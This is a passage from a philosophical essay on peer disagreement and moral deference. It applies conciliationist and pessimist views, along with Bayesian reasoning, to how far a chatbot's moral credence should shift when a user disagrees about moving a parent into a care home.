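Kelly also suspects that the equal weight view depends on a very strong assumption, that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. If 0.7 and a slightly lower figure are both reasonable, it is unclear why two people who hold them should adjust their confidence when they learn that they disagree. Christensen once thought the equal weight view and this assumption were closely related, but told the interview site 3:16 that they now seem "pretty much separate issues". Even in 2007, Christensen argued that conciliation could be defended without the assumption. Evidence may allow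 a range of opinions, but a wide disagreement suggests that at least one person is outside that range.

### Whether people can treat themselves as instruments

Conciliationists often compare people to instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75 degrees, holding one of them is no reason to trust it more. David Enoch objected in 2010 that people cannot treat themselves as "truthometers", devices that track the truth with a certain probability. They have to assess a peer's reliability from their own point of view. They judge the peer's track record as they see it, and a new disagreement looks like another mark against it. Enoch concludes that, without a special reason to the contrary, people may trust themselves more than the peer.

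Elga would say this repeats the racetrack mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further replies. First, we also judge someone to be a peer from our own point of view, so giving ground does not require a neutral standpoint. Second, if trust in oneself could justify standing firm, a novice could apparently use it to justify standing firm against an expert.

Enoch's argument is more persuasive in ethics than in the restaurant case. The diners can check old bills with a calculator, but without agreed moral answers, it is hard to judge a peer's record independently of one's own moral views.

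### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Philosophers who are peers disagree about conciliationism. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believed the equal weight view would therefore have to become less confident in it. In 2009 Christensen thought that opinion was split about evenly. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) describes the attention conciliationism has received since its introduction as largely negative, so this problem for the view has probably grown.

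It is also unclear how confident a conciliationist should remain in conciliationism after yielding to its opponents. Becoming less confident in it gives them less reason to yield to anyone, including those same opponents. In a later paper, Elga argued that a basic rule for forming beliefs cannot undermine itself in this way, because in some situations it would give incompatible instructions. Elga proposed giving ground to peers on everything except the rule itself. This restores consistency, but many people will see it as special pleading.

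Christensen thinks the objection would also count against reasonable rules. Under a rule of minimal humility, people who have thought casually about something for ten minutes should become less confident if they learn that many smarter and better-informed people have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite view. This rule could also undermine itself if enough such people came to reject it, but that is hardly a reason to reject it now. Any view on which other people's disagreement sometimes matters could undermine itself in the same way.

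Christensen admits, however, that hardly anyone rejects minimal humility, while many good philosophers reject conciliationism. Conciliationists should therefore not be confident that they are right. Bogardus (2009) offers a way out based on the difference between knowing something from reports and knowing it by direct acquaintance. But if conciliationists can claim direct acquaintance with the truth of their principle, their opponents can presumably claim the same for theirs.

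The objection is a good reason not to apply the equal weight view mechanically, as though the philosophical question were settled. It does not show that conciliationism is false, since a principle can be true even if nobody is currently entitled to be sure of it.

### Why opponents on abortion may not be peers

If people applied the equal weight view to ethics as they would to a restaurant bill, few could keep firm moral convictions, because most know of thoughtful, well-informed people who disagree with them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and answers it with the case of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may let some dying infants go untreated, and how large a part rights should play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about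 most of these questions.

When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has her views on these allied questions, and they lead her to expect that Beth will be wrong about abortion too. By Elga's test, Beth is Ann's peer on this question only if Ann thinks they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Ann does not think so, even though she may consider Beth just as intelligent, informed and honest as herself, so she need not give Beth's opinion equal weight. If Beth has been wrong about allied questions consistently enough, Elga thinks Beth's disagreement should make Ann more confident.

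Elga denies that this permits people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He says the rule concerns the mere fact of disagreement, and everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. People also don't divide neatly into camps. A friend who differs only a little on related questions may be nearly a peer, and their dissent should then count for a lot. Elga thinks the equal weight view requires much more deference than most people show.

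Even so, Ann seems to be doing what Elga condemned at the racetrack. She compares Beth's answers with her own, counts the differences as Beth's mistakes, and concludes that Beth is the worse judge. Elga's best defense is that the friends at the races had a reason, separate from the disputed races, to consider themselves equally good judges. Ann may have no such reason to consider Beth her equal in ethics. If she had one, she could not rank Beth lower just by counting their disagreements. Elga's argument therefore justifies some dogmatism toward bare opinions from the other side, but only when there is no reason outside the dispute to trust the judgment of the people who hold them.

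### How much common ground a deep dispute leaves

Ann could instead treat abortion and all the allied questions as one large dispute and set aside her views on all of them. Elga thinks she would then have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Similarly, people can still have an opinion of a film star after setting aside what the tabloids report, but not after setting aside their belief that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether she thinks that predicts good moral judgment depends partly on her ethical views.

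Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that conciliationism does not lead to moral skepticism. On her account, a disagreement calls for revision to the extent that one has independent reason to think one is mistaken. An opponent's view provides such a reason only if one has grounds outside the dispute for thinking the opponent reliable. The deeper the dispute, the more beliefs one has to set aside, and the fewer remain to establish that the opponent is a peer.

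The argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. One could require people to give ground unless they have independent reason to think their opponent is more likely than they are to be wrong. Christensen warns that this would lead to almost total skepticism, because an opponent might challenge nearly all of a person's beliefs at once and leave them no basis for a reply. He tentatively suggests that people should instead give ground only to the extent that they have strong independent reason to think the opponent is likely to be right. Kelly's example of a Holocaust denier, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the choice matters. People who set aside all their evidence that the Holocaust happened may have little left with which to fault the denier. But they also have no good reason to trust the denier, so Christensen's alternative allows them to stand firm.

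Oddly, a small moral disagreement can be more unsettling than a vast one. Someone who shares most of our outlook but condemns a particular decision should give us pause, while someone who rejects the whole outlook may not. This makes some sense, because dissent from a like-minded person is more likely to reveal a slip in our reasoning. But it also means that people with thoroughly bad values will get little correction from those who differ with them most. Vavova's argument does not make their values reasonable, since a person can have no reason to change a belief and still lack a good reason to hold it.

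Elga and Vavova may also underestimate how often people who disagree have enough common ground to assess each other's reliability. Christensen mentions the objection that Beth's honesty, intelligence and familiarity with the arguments could be enough for Ann to form some opinion of her reliability. Ann and Beth would probably also agree that people judge worse when they are rushed, misinformed about the facts or protecting their own interests. This common ground will not settle which of them is more reliable, but it may make it unreasonable for Ann to give Beth's view no weight.

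### Trusting one's own moral intuitions

Ralph Wedgwood argues that one can stand firm even if one's opponent has made no other mistake. As Christensen explains it, one's own intuitions can guide one's beliefs directly, while someone else's can influence them only through one's knowledge that the other person has them. Wedgwood suggests that this difference makes it rational to favor one's own intuitions to some extent, even without independent reason to think them more accurate.

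Christensen agrees that the difference exists but thinks we still need an explanation of why it should justify extra confidence. One of Christensen's examples from 2007 is awkward for Wedgwood. Two people can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime without consciously calculating, and both are extremely accurate, though not infallible. A number then seems prime to one of them and not to the other. It seems clear that both should become less sure, although each is directly guided only by their own impression. A defender of Wedgwood could answer that these two have a record of correct answers that others can check, and that people have no such record for their moral intuitions. The lack of a record makes it harder to show that an opponent's intuitions deserve equal trust, but it gives no one a reason to think their own are good.

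Wedgwood's argument comes closer to justifying dogmatism than Elga's or Vavova's, because anyone can use it against anyone, however poor their own intuitions. The argument is limited, though, because a bias toward oneself need not be absolute. A person may still have an intuition after learning that 10,000 peers and superiors reject it, but few would think it reasonable to trust it as much as before.

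### The care home, if the user were a peer

Suppose that the chatbot and the user in the care-home case are peers. (Whether users really are a model's peers is a separate matter.) The chatbot gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7, and the user's "I think it would be wrong" reflects an equally strong lean the other way, so that the user's figure is 0.3. Suppose also that they share all the relevant evidence, and that this evidence really supports 0.7. The views then lead to different answers:

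| View | New credence in "permissible" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.5 | each was equally likely to be right |
| Kelly's 2005 view | 0.7 | the two opinions cancel, and the evidence remains |
| Total evidence | between 0.5 and 0.7 | the evidence and the opinions both count |
| Justificationist | close to 0.5 | a lean of 0.7 is too weak to justify standing firm |
| Extra trust in oneself | between 0.5 and 0.7 | one's own judgment counts for somewhat more |

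If the chatbot had misjudged the evidence, and the evidence really supported 0.3, Kelly's 2005 view would require it to move to the user's figure. The equal weight view would still require it to move to 0.5. The chatbot would have difficulty telling whether it had misjudged the evidence.

Elga's treatment of Ann and Beth gives the chatbot little support for keeping its view. To rely on it, the chatbot would have to think the user wrong about related questions, such as what children owe their parents or when illness can release someone from a promise. One sentence about one decision shows almost nothing about the user's views on these questions. If the user then said that no promise may ever be broken, the chatbot might have grounds to stop treating them as a peer.

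The assumption of shared evidence is also unrealistic, because the user knows the parent and has probably left things out. Kelly's argument for standing firm applies only to people with the same evidence, and Kelly agrees that an opinion deserves considerable weight when it probably rests on evidence one lacks. Christensen likewise thinks peers should give ground when their evidence is different but equally good, as when two people polled separate samples of the same size.

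The drop from 0.7 to 0.55 in the original example would therefore fall slightly short of what the equal weight view requires from a peer. It would fit the total evidence view and also suit someone who gives their own judgment a little extra weight. On Kelly's 2005 view, it would be a mistake only if 0.7 was the right reading of the evidence and the user's opinion rested only on things the chatbot had already heard.

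## Can a moral view be taken on someone else's word?

It is normal for a traveler to ask a stranger when the next train leaves and believe the answer, but it would be odd to ask the same stranger whether eating meat is wrong and simply believe the answer. Many philosophers think this would be odd even if the traveler knew that the stranger was an excellent judge of moral questions. If they are right, the chatbot in the care-home case could know exactly how reliable its user is and still have reason not to adopt the user's view.

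Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as dependably as a map app gives directions. Howell is happy to rely on a phone to find a restaurant, but thinks something is wrong with people who look up whether they may push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Philosophers who share this reaction are called pessimists about moral deference, the practice of holding a moral view because someone else holds it. Optimists think moral deference is no more problematic than any other kind. Pessimists rarely claim that moral deference is always wrong, since small children need it. Roger Crisp, for example, defends pessimism as the view that something always counts against relying on moral testimony, even when relying on it is best overall.

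### Moral claims and hidden facts

The dispute is about pure moral testimony, which *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) defines as testimony on a specifically moral matter, given without supporting reasons. "It is wrong to eat animals" is an example. Howell points out that deference also depends on what keeps a belief in place. If a friend's remark leads you to notice a reason, and you then hold the view for that reason, you have not deferred.

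In many apparent cases of moral deference, one person is relying on another's knowledge of the facts. Someone might accept another person's view that eating meat is wrong because that person knows more about which animals can suffer. Howell sees little wrong with this, but is somewhat more troubled by a believer who asks a priest whether to lie to their parents about how good their parenting was, even if the priest only weighs values that the believer already holds. The most troubling case is someone who adopts an entirely new value because the priest holds it.

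In the care-home case, the user says "I think it would be wrong" without giving reasons, but they may know relevant facts they haven't mentioned. If the chatbot shifts because it thinks the user has probably noticed something about the parent that counts against the move, it is relying on the user for facts, which a pessimist can accept. If the user had already described everything relevant and the chatbot still shifted, it would be trusting the user's judgment of how much a promise matters. Nobody can say exactly how much of a real shift comes from each kind of trust, but the factual part should shrink as the user describes the situation more fully.

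### Knowledge that one may not be entitled to use

Howell doubts that moral deference seems odd only because reliable moral judges are hard to identify, which is the simplest explanation. People who have lost their memory can sensibly trust an old diary for their spouse's name. But if the diary also showed that they once thought abortion wrong, it would be strange to readopt that view on the spot, even with no reason to think their earlier self dishonest or a poor judge. Deference also seems, if anything, worse on questions that almost nobody disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, even though reliable sources on these are easy to find. Hills adds that doubts about the reliability of moral judgment also apply to one's own, yet pessimists about moral deference want people to use their own judgment.

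In 2007, Robert Hopkins therefore proposed a different problem with relying on moral testimony: "Testimony might make moral knowledge available, but one should not exploit that resource" (quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*). For Hopkins, morality requires people to grasp for themselves the reasons behind their moral views. A similar rule applies in peer review. A referee who knows that the other referee is the better judge should still not copy the other's verdict, even though copying would make the report more accurate.

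Hills gives the most detailed account of this grasp. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can work out from the reason that the act is wrong, and they can supply the reason when given only the verdict. They can also do both in a similar case where the reason is slightly different. Hills thinks people acquire these abilities mostly through practice, so hearing a verdict will seldom provide them.

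Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and partly because it allows them to do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right may mean well, but isn't responding to what makes it right. Hills accepts that this is an ideal and that some people fall too far short of it to rely on themselves. For example, someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to imitate a virtuous person who has one and stops.

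*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can sometimes give understanding, because listeners often work out much of the reasoning from what they already believe. A 2013 blog post called *Testimony and Moral Understanding* grants that testimony gives only knowledge, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored it. That denial seems right, since students who have seen the answer at the back of the book can still work out the proof, and may find it easier.

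### Deference and character

Howell also doubts that understanding is what deferential people lack. Howell imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google whether needless pain is bad and works out the rest himself. He can explain and apply his views as well as anyone, but something still seems to be missing. Another invented character, Ursula, reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but can't explain why and leaves the theory to others. She lacks understanding in Hills's sense, but most people would admire her more than Urkel.

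Howell argues that deference is troubling because it bypasses character. A virtue joins beliefs to feelings, motives and habits, but testimony usually supplies only the belief. Someone may learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it, or learn that they ought to give to the needy without feeling moved to give. A belief acquired this way may also be cut off from the person's other moral beliefs, so that they don't see what follows from it or what it conflicts with.

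Howell faults the person rather than the act of deferring. People who could learn a moral fact only by deferring, or who would find any other way very hard, should perhaps almost always defer. Hills replies that people can also "just see" that helping the needy is right without caring very much, so the gap between belief and motive is not unique to testimony. Trusting a reliable person could be a first step toward virtue, if the feelings and the connections with other beliefs come later.

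### Does the oddness tell against moral facts?

Sarah McGrath (2009, 2011) drew a more radical lesson, that there may be no deep and unobvious moral facts. If there were, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to these people should then seem no more peculiar than deferring about geography, as McGrath puts it in a passage quoted in Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012). But it does seem peculiar. According to Reisner and Van Weelden's *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (2015), McGrath thinks non-cognitivists, who deny that there are strictly speaking any moral truths, can explain this much more easily. If "wrong" only expresses disapproval, a listener can learn from it only how the speaker feels.

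This would be a problem for anyone who wants to treat a user's moral opinion as evidence, but the argument is weaker than it first appears. Hills and Sliwa both point out that the more sophisticated alternatives to moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) still allow talk of moral truth or give people reason to heed each other's moral judgments. These theories therefore face the same puzzle. Sliwa thinks the simpler theories that avoid the puzzle are implausible because they can't account for moral disagreement.

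Someone who believes in moral facts might respond to McGrath that these facts are accessible to everyone, so asking about them is lazy. McGrath replies that, judging by how much sincere people disagree, many moral truths are not accessible to everyone in any ordinary sense. They may be accessible in the way the answer to a very long sum is, but nobody objects to trusting someone else's answer to a long sum.

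### Why people ask for moral advice

Optimists begin with cases where relying on someone's moral judgment seems sensible. In one that Karen Jones described in 1999, Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is bad at recognizing instances that aren't blatant. The women he lives with call certain would-be housemates sexist, and he can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

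Sliwa argues that people take moral views on someone else's word all the time when they ask friends for advice. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more. They already know that Tom's parents would agree. It would suit them to think it fair, and they worry that this is affecting their judgment, so they ask a friend. People may also ask a friend who is better at telling fair from unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Hills doesn't object to advice, which she distinguishes from testimony because the listener assesses it critically. Sliwa answers that Tom and Sara should perhaps avoid thinking about it more, since their bias could affect that thinking too.

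Sliwa then tries to explain away the cases that make deference look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask, but once he is that confused, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and just believes a friend. The problem there is that the question is so controversial that another sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is authentic, its owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. Other people ask for moral guidance so that they can blame someone else if things go badly. Lewis (2020) replies that explanations of this kind, even taken together, don't cover every troubling case.

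In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people ought to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer. In one example, emotion easily sways his judgments about military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. When they have disagreed, Enoch has usually come to accept the colleague's view. Insisting on his own judgment in the next case would seem self-indulgent when other people's lives are at stake. The example also shows how someone might assess another person's moral track record without an agreed set of answers. Enoch can compare his colleague's first opinions with his own later, calmer ones.

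Reisner and Van Weelden make a similar point with the example of Gillian, a sailor stranded among warring islanders. She can take either an e-reader that displays a moral expert's verdicts or a pill that speeds up her own less reliable reasoning. Advising her to take the pill means asking her to accept more false moral beliefs, and probably more wrongdoing, so that she can think for herself. The case counts heavily against the view that expert moral testimony gives no reason for belief, but not against Crisp's more modest pessimism.

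Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, also defends a modest view, that moral deference is often appropriate but needs a justification that factual deference doesn't. People may let a friend work out the tip simply because it's convenient, but convenience isn't a good enough reason to let the friend work out whether a war is just. Fileva rejects the explanations based on understanding, feeling and virtue, because we allow people to rely on intuitions they can't explain or on arguments that stir no feeling in them. Fileva thinks the better explanation is that modern Western societies treat moral inquiry as a shared task to which every competent adult must contribute. Communities that look to scripture or to elders may see much less wrong with deference.

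Few pessimists about moral testimony now deny that a reliable person's word can give moral knowledge. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, thinks it plainly can, and McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony passes on justification just as other testimony does. The remaining dispute is mostly about what listeners should do with this evidence.

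### From refusing to defer to refusing to move

Even so, pessimism might seem to require a chatbot to ignore its user's bare opinion. Hills drew a conclusion of this kind about people in a 2010 book, *The Beloved Self*. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral belief should aim at understanding, so people should base their moral beliefs on the reasons that make them true.
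2. The fact that someone else thinks an act is wrong can't be part of why it is wrong.
3. People who give weight to that fact are therefore not forming their moral beliefs for the right reasons.
4. So people should not revise a moral belief merely because someone disagrees.

Hills accepts that people can learn from an opponent. If an argument about factory farming brings out new facts about how farms treat animals, those facts could help explain why eating meat is wrong, and people should respond to them. Hills also calls the disagreement itself "significant and relevant evidence", but thinks people who want to understand morality should not take it into account. This is a moral version of the steadfast view, and it would keep the care-home chatbot at 0.7 however good the user's judgment was.

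Fritz replies that people who encounter disagreement can become less confident while keeping their belief, suspend judgment, or switch to the other person's view. Only those who switch end up holding a moral belief on someone else's word. An objection to deference therefore applies only to switching, and Hills needs a further argument against the two milder responses.

To show that someone can give weight to a bare opinion without losing any understanding, Fritz compares two people who base all their moral beliefs on careful thought about the reasons. Ephraim ignores what others think. Wanda follows a version of Christensen's rule of minimal humility, but never loses so much confidence that she gives up her belief. She can still explain her view, apply it to new cases and act on it for the right reasons.

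Suspending judgment is harder to defend, since people who no longer believe something can't understand why it is true. But people also suspend judgment for other reasons, such as needing more time to think, and Hills can't object to that. Fritz adds that anyone who aims at moral understanding must also want to avoid mistaking a fluent explanation of something false for understanding. A sensible person's disagreement may be the only sign of that mistake.

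Howell's worries about character don't support steadfastness either. Becoming less sure weakens an existing belief rather than adding one that is cut off from all the others. People who defer could often have looked for the arguments instead, but it would be very odd to look for arguments that justify becoming exactly 20% less confident.

Fritz's case against the step from pessimism to steadfastness is convincing, but it leaves the problem of how far confidence should fall. On a yes-or-no question, becoming less confident in "permissible" means becoming more confident in "wrong". If the user was right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule would lower the chatbot's credence in "permissible" from 0.7 to 0.21. The chatbot would then think the move probably wrong solely on the user's word, which looks like partial deference. Fritz suggests a possible solution that separates credences from outright beliefs.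 Credences might follow the other person's credentials, while the standards for outright moral belief might be much stricter. The chatbot could then have a credence of 0.21 that the move is permissible and still decline to assert that it is wrong. This is consistent, but it offers limited help to someone who has to decide about a care home by Friday.

### An opinion as evidence about one's own judgment

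Another way to stop short of deference is to treat the opinion only as higher-order evidence. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone's word, but sometimes reasonable to revise one. They compare two history professors, Able and Mable, who have read the same books and disagree about whether Richard III killed the princes in the Tower. Mable can treat Able's opinion as a sign that she may have misread the evidence, rather than as a further clue about Richard, and become less sure of her conclusion without adopting his.

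Most pessimist reasons don't apply when testimony only makes a person less sure of a moral view. If a moral judgment must be backed by the right feelings or by understanding, a person who merely becomes less sure has not formed a new judgment without them. The feelings may also follow the doubt, as when people resent a supposed enemy less once they begin to doubt that the enemy wronged them.

The objection from autonomy is harder to answer. Crisp thinks that people who accept moral testimony give someone else control of their moral sensibility, and it would be strange if this applied to forming judgments but not to revising them. Lee and colleagues answer that people who revise in this way are assessing their own reliability, not taking a moral view from anyone. Suppose a trustworthy source tells you that an undetectable drug was affecting you when you last made a moral judgment. You should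 clearly become less confident in that judgment, and doing so seems a good example of governing yourself.

Lee and colleagues don't say how far confidence should fall, but their distinction suggests a limit. Faulty reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, so one's credence should return to where it would have been without that reasoning. Suppose the chatbot would have been at 0.5 before it weighed up this particular promise. If it takes the user's disagreement only as evidence that the weighing went wrong, its credence could fall from 0.7 toward 0.5, but not below it. The drop to 0.55 is within this limit. A drop to 0.21 would exceed it, because the chatbot would have to treat the user's opinion as evidence about the care home itself. Bayes' rule makes no such distinction, so people who accept the limit must give a reliable moral judge less weight than they would give an equally reliable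 judge of facts.

Lee and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that moral testimony may count for less when it comes from people who don't live by it. Suppose two equally accurate moral judges say that eating meat is wrong. One avoids meat, while the other eats only steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues think the second person's opinion deserves less weight, perhaps none, although the same person's opinion about a restaurant bill would count as usual. One possible reason is that moral inquiry aims to improve what people do as well as what they think. But if the two are equally accurate, it is hard to see why the second one's opinion is worse evidence, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares their intuition.

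### Do these reasons apply to a model that gives advice?

In Howell's story people defer to a machine, whereas in the care-home case a machine defers to a person. These philosophers were not writing about that situation, so applying their arguments to it is extrapolation.

The reasons against moral deference that concern feeling and motivation seem to apply least to chatbots. Howell worries that people who learn on someone's word that suffering is bad may remain indifferent to it. A chatbot has nothing comparable to lose unless it has feelings or a character that deference could stunt. Much the same is true of objections based on autonomy, and of Hills's concern that people should do the right thing for the right reasons.

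Howell says that people with many beliefs cut off from the rest of their beliefs make moral demands that seem random, and that others find it hard to trust them. This applies to a model whatever it is like inside. A chatbot that gave its users opposite verdicts on the same facts would be unpredictable in this way to a very large number of people.

Understanding matters too, though for a different reason. Someone who defers about their own life goes without understanding, whereas an adviser who defers leaves the person asking for advice without it. A user who wants to know whether the move would be wrong needs considerations to weigh, and a chatbot that says "wrong" because the user did only repeats the user's opinion. Hills's list of abilities is also a poor test here, because language models are good at producing explanations. A chatbot might explain and apply a verdict very well after adopting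 it only because the user had stated it.

Sliwa's defense of advice mostly counts against deferring to the user. Tom and Sara ask a friend because the friend doesn't share their stake in the answer. If the friend adopted whatever view they leaned toward, the friend would adopt their bias too, and asking would be pointless. Similarly, the care-home user may want a chatbot's opinion because of their exhaustion or guilt.

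Enoch's argument could instead support shifting toward the user's view. If the user judged such questions better than the chatbot, the chatbot would be more likely to give bad advice by holding to its own view, and the parent might suffer for it. Whether it should worry about this depends on how good a judge the user is compared with the chatbot.

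## How much is one user's moral opinion worth to a language model?

The care-home user has known the parent for a lifetime and has thought about the promise for years. The chatbot has only one short description, but it was trained on more writing about promises, illness and old age than anyone could read. Each has advantages the other lacks, so it isn't obvious whether they are peers. Even a user with good judgment may add little to what a model has already learned from millions of other people.

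### Whether the user is the model's peer

Peers don't have to match in every respect, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an advantage in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The user has better evidence, some of which may be hard to put into words. After months of visits, the user may have noticed that the parent is calm only in familiar rooms, and may feel that the move would be wrong without being able to say why. The model has access to more arguments and comparable cases, and it isn't exhausted.

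The user also has a stake in the answer. A carer who badly needs rest has a motive to think the move is fine, so their approval is weak evidence, and an objection would count for more because it goes against their interest. Guilt could reverse this by giving them a motive to think the move is wrong. When it is unclear whether exhaustion or guilt is stronger, the model has little basis for adjusting its view in either direction.

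Whether two people are peers can also depend on how sure one of them already is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks Taylor is as likely as they are to judge the question correctly. That person can still be 95% sure that if Taylor turned out to deny it, Taylor would be wrong. A model could reasonably take this attitude to a user who defended tormenting animals for fun, but not to one who disagreed with it about the care home, where its own credence is only 0.7.

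Usually the model knows nothing about the user's track record. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, thinks conciliationism provides no guidance in such cases. In her example, two people disagree about whether an ice jam caused a leak in an office ceiling, and one of them knows only that the other is human and disagrees. The stranger might be a Californian who has never seen snow or someone from Wisconsin who has seen a lot of it. Without a view of the stranger's reliability, the first person has no idea how to take the opinion into account. Sarah McGrath has defended a more generous default, that given our circumstances we should regard other people as our moral peers. Sherman challenges this default in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*.

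The chatbot has a little more information than the person with the leak. The user made the promise and has been looking after the parent, which is a good reason to trust them about the particulars. The chatbot has much less evidence of how well the user weighs a promise against exhaustion, and treating the user's judgment as equal to its own by default would require some estimate of how well it does this itself.

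### How far a model can trust its own view

According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), several studies found that people judged models' moral advice more balanced or empathetic than human advice, though they remained reluctant to hand over moral authority to machines. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, mention a study in which a language model rivaled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. But a fluent answer can impress people and still be wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

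Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic than most researchers who have tested models for competence. They reexamined dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. In open-ended answers, three leading models covered about 70% of these points. When asked to write such a list themselves, the models covered 84% to 89% and added many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. But much smaller models covered 81% to 86% in their lists, though their open-ended answers were far worse. Listing considerations therefore seems to be the easy part. The care-home user and the chatbot could probably agree on the list and still disagree about how much the promise matters.

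The evidence on how models weigh moral values is less encouraging. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as a betrayal and an act of cruelty, and asked which was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three fits its choices. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking at least loosely, but only 8 did when at least 90% of the choices in every pair had to follow that ranking. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst with one order and as nearly the least bad with the other.

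Wasson and colleagues, who note that people show similar order effects, ran the models without letting them reason first. Tennant and colleagues left reasoning on and still found that changing the order of the considerations for and against an act changed 13% to 22% of judgments, depending on the model. Splitting the same considerations across two messages changed 10% to 24%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and may well be less sensitive to such changes.

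One could ask a model the question both ways round and average the answers. This should remove some of the noise, but the average may not match the model's answer to any one wording. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the results, four of the five models appeared to rank values in nearly the same sensible order, even though the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones.

A model's moral leaning could be consistent and still be wrong. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral values from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. Models that disagree with each other can't all be right, though differing from the public isn't in itself a mistake. Some of their leanings presumably come from their developers' choices about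 data, raters and guidelines. If a developer would have produced the same leaning whether or not it was correct, the leaning is no evidence of what is right. The user's upbringing raises the same doubt about the user's opinion, so this argument is a reason for less confidence in both views and doesn't favor the user's.

A model that distrusts its own moral view should be easier to persuade, but its distrust doesn't make the user a better judge. If the user is right 60% of the time, their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 whether the model's confidence in its own view starts at 0.7 or has fallen back to 0.5.

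### The argument that the opinion has already been counted

A ratio of 1.5 may be too high even for a user who is right 60% of the time. A language model's training data include a vast amount of human writing, which should show roughly how opinion divides on familiar moral questions. Suppose the data establish that 60% of people think a certain act is wrong, a figure separate from the user's 60% accuracy. A randomly chosen person will then say "wrong" with probability 0.6 whether the act is wrong or permissible, because the established share is the same in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the opinion should not change the model's answer at all.

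This holds even if people are good judges of right and wrong. If they are, more of them will condemn an act when it is wrong, so the 60% figure is evidence that the model should count once. Hearing one more person's opinion then adds no evidence, because the figure already includes it.

In practice, a model will know the division of opinion only roughly. Suppose it starts out expecting about 60% of people to condemn the act if it is wrong and about 40% if it is permissible, and is as unsure of each figure as if it had come from a sample of ten. It then hears *n* people chosen at random, of whom *k* say "wrong". On a standard statistical model, the probability that the next person will say "wrong" is (6 + *k*)/(10 + *n*) if the act is wrong and (4 + *k*)/(10 + *n*) if it is permissible, so

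*likelihood ratio of one more "wrong" = (6 + k) / (4 + k)*

If 60% of the people it hears say "wrong", and its credence in "permissible" is 0.7 after taking them all into account, one more "wrong" has these effects:

| Opinions already heard | Likelihood ratio of one more "wrong" | Credence in "permissible" afterward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.70 |

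These figures are invented, but opinions from a single population lose evidential value in this way whatever the starting numbers. On a question that thousands of people have argued about in public, one more person's opinion, given without reasons, adds almost no evidence.

The argument assumes that the division of opinion has already influenced the model's view. But a model might report correctly that 60% of people condemn an act while its own leaning comes entirely from its developer's guidelines, in which case it has failed to count those opinions. Giving the whole 60% its proper weight would correct this better than shifting a little for each user who happens to mention the subject.

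### Does it matter that the user did not copy anyone?

Philosophers have made a version of this argument about people, and applying it to language models is an inference from their work. Elga wrote in 2010 that a further opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already taken into account, and called this "completely uncontroversial". Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains dependence in terms of prediction. A further opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already knew.

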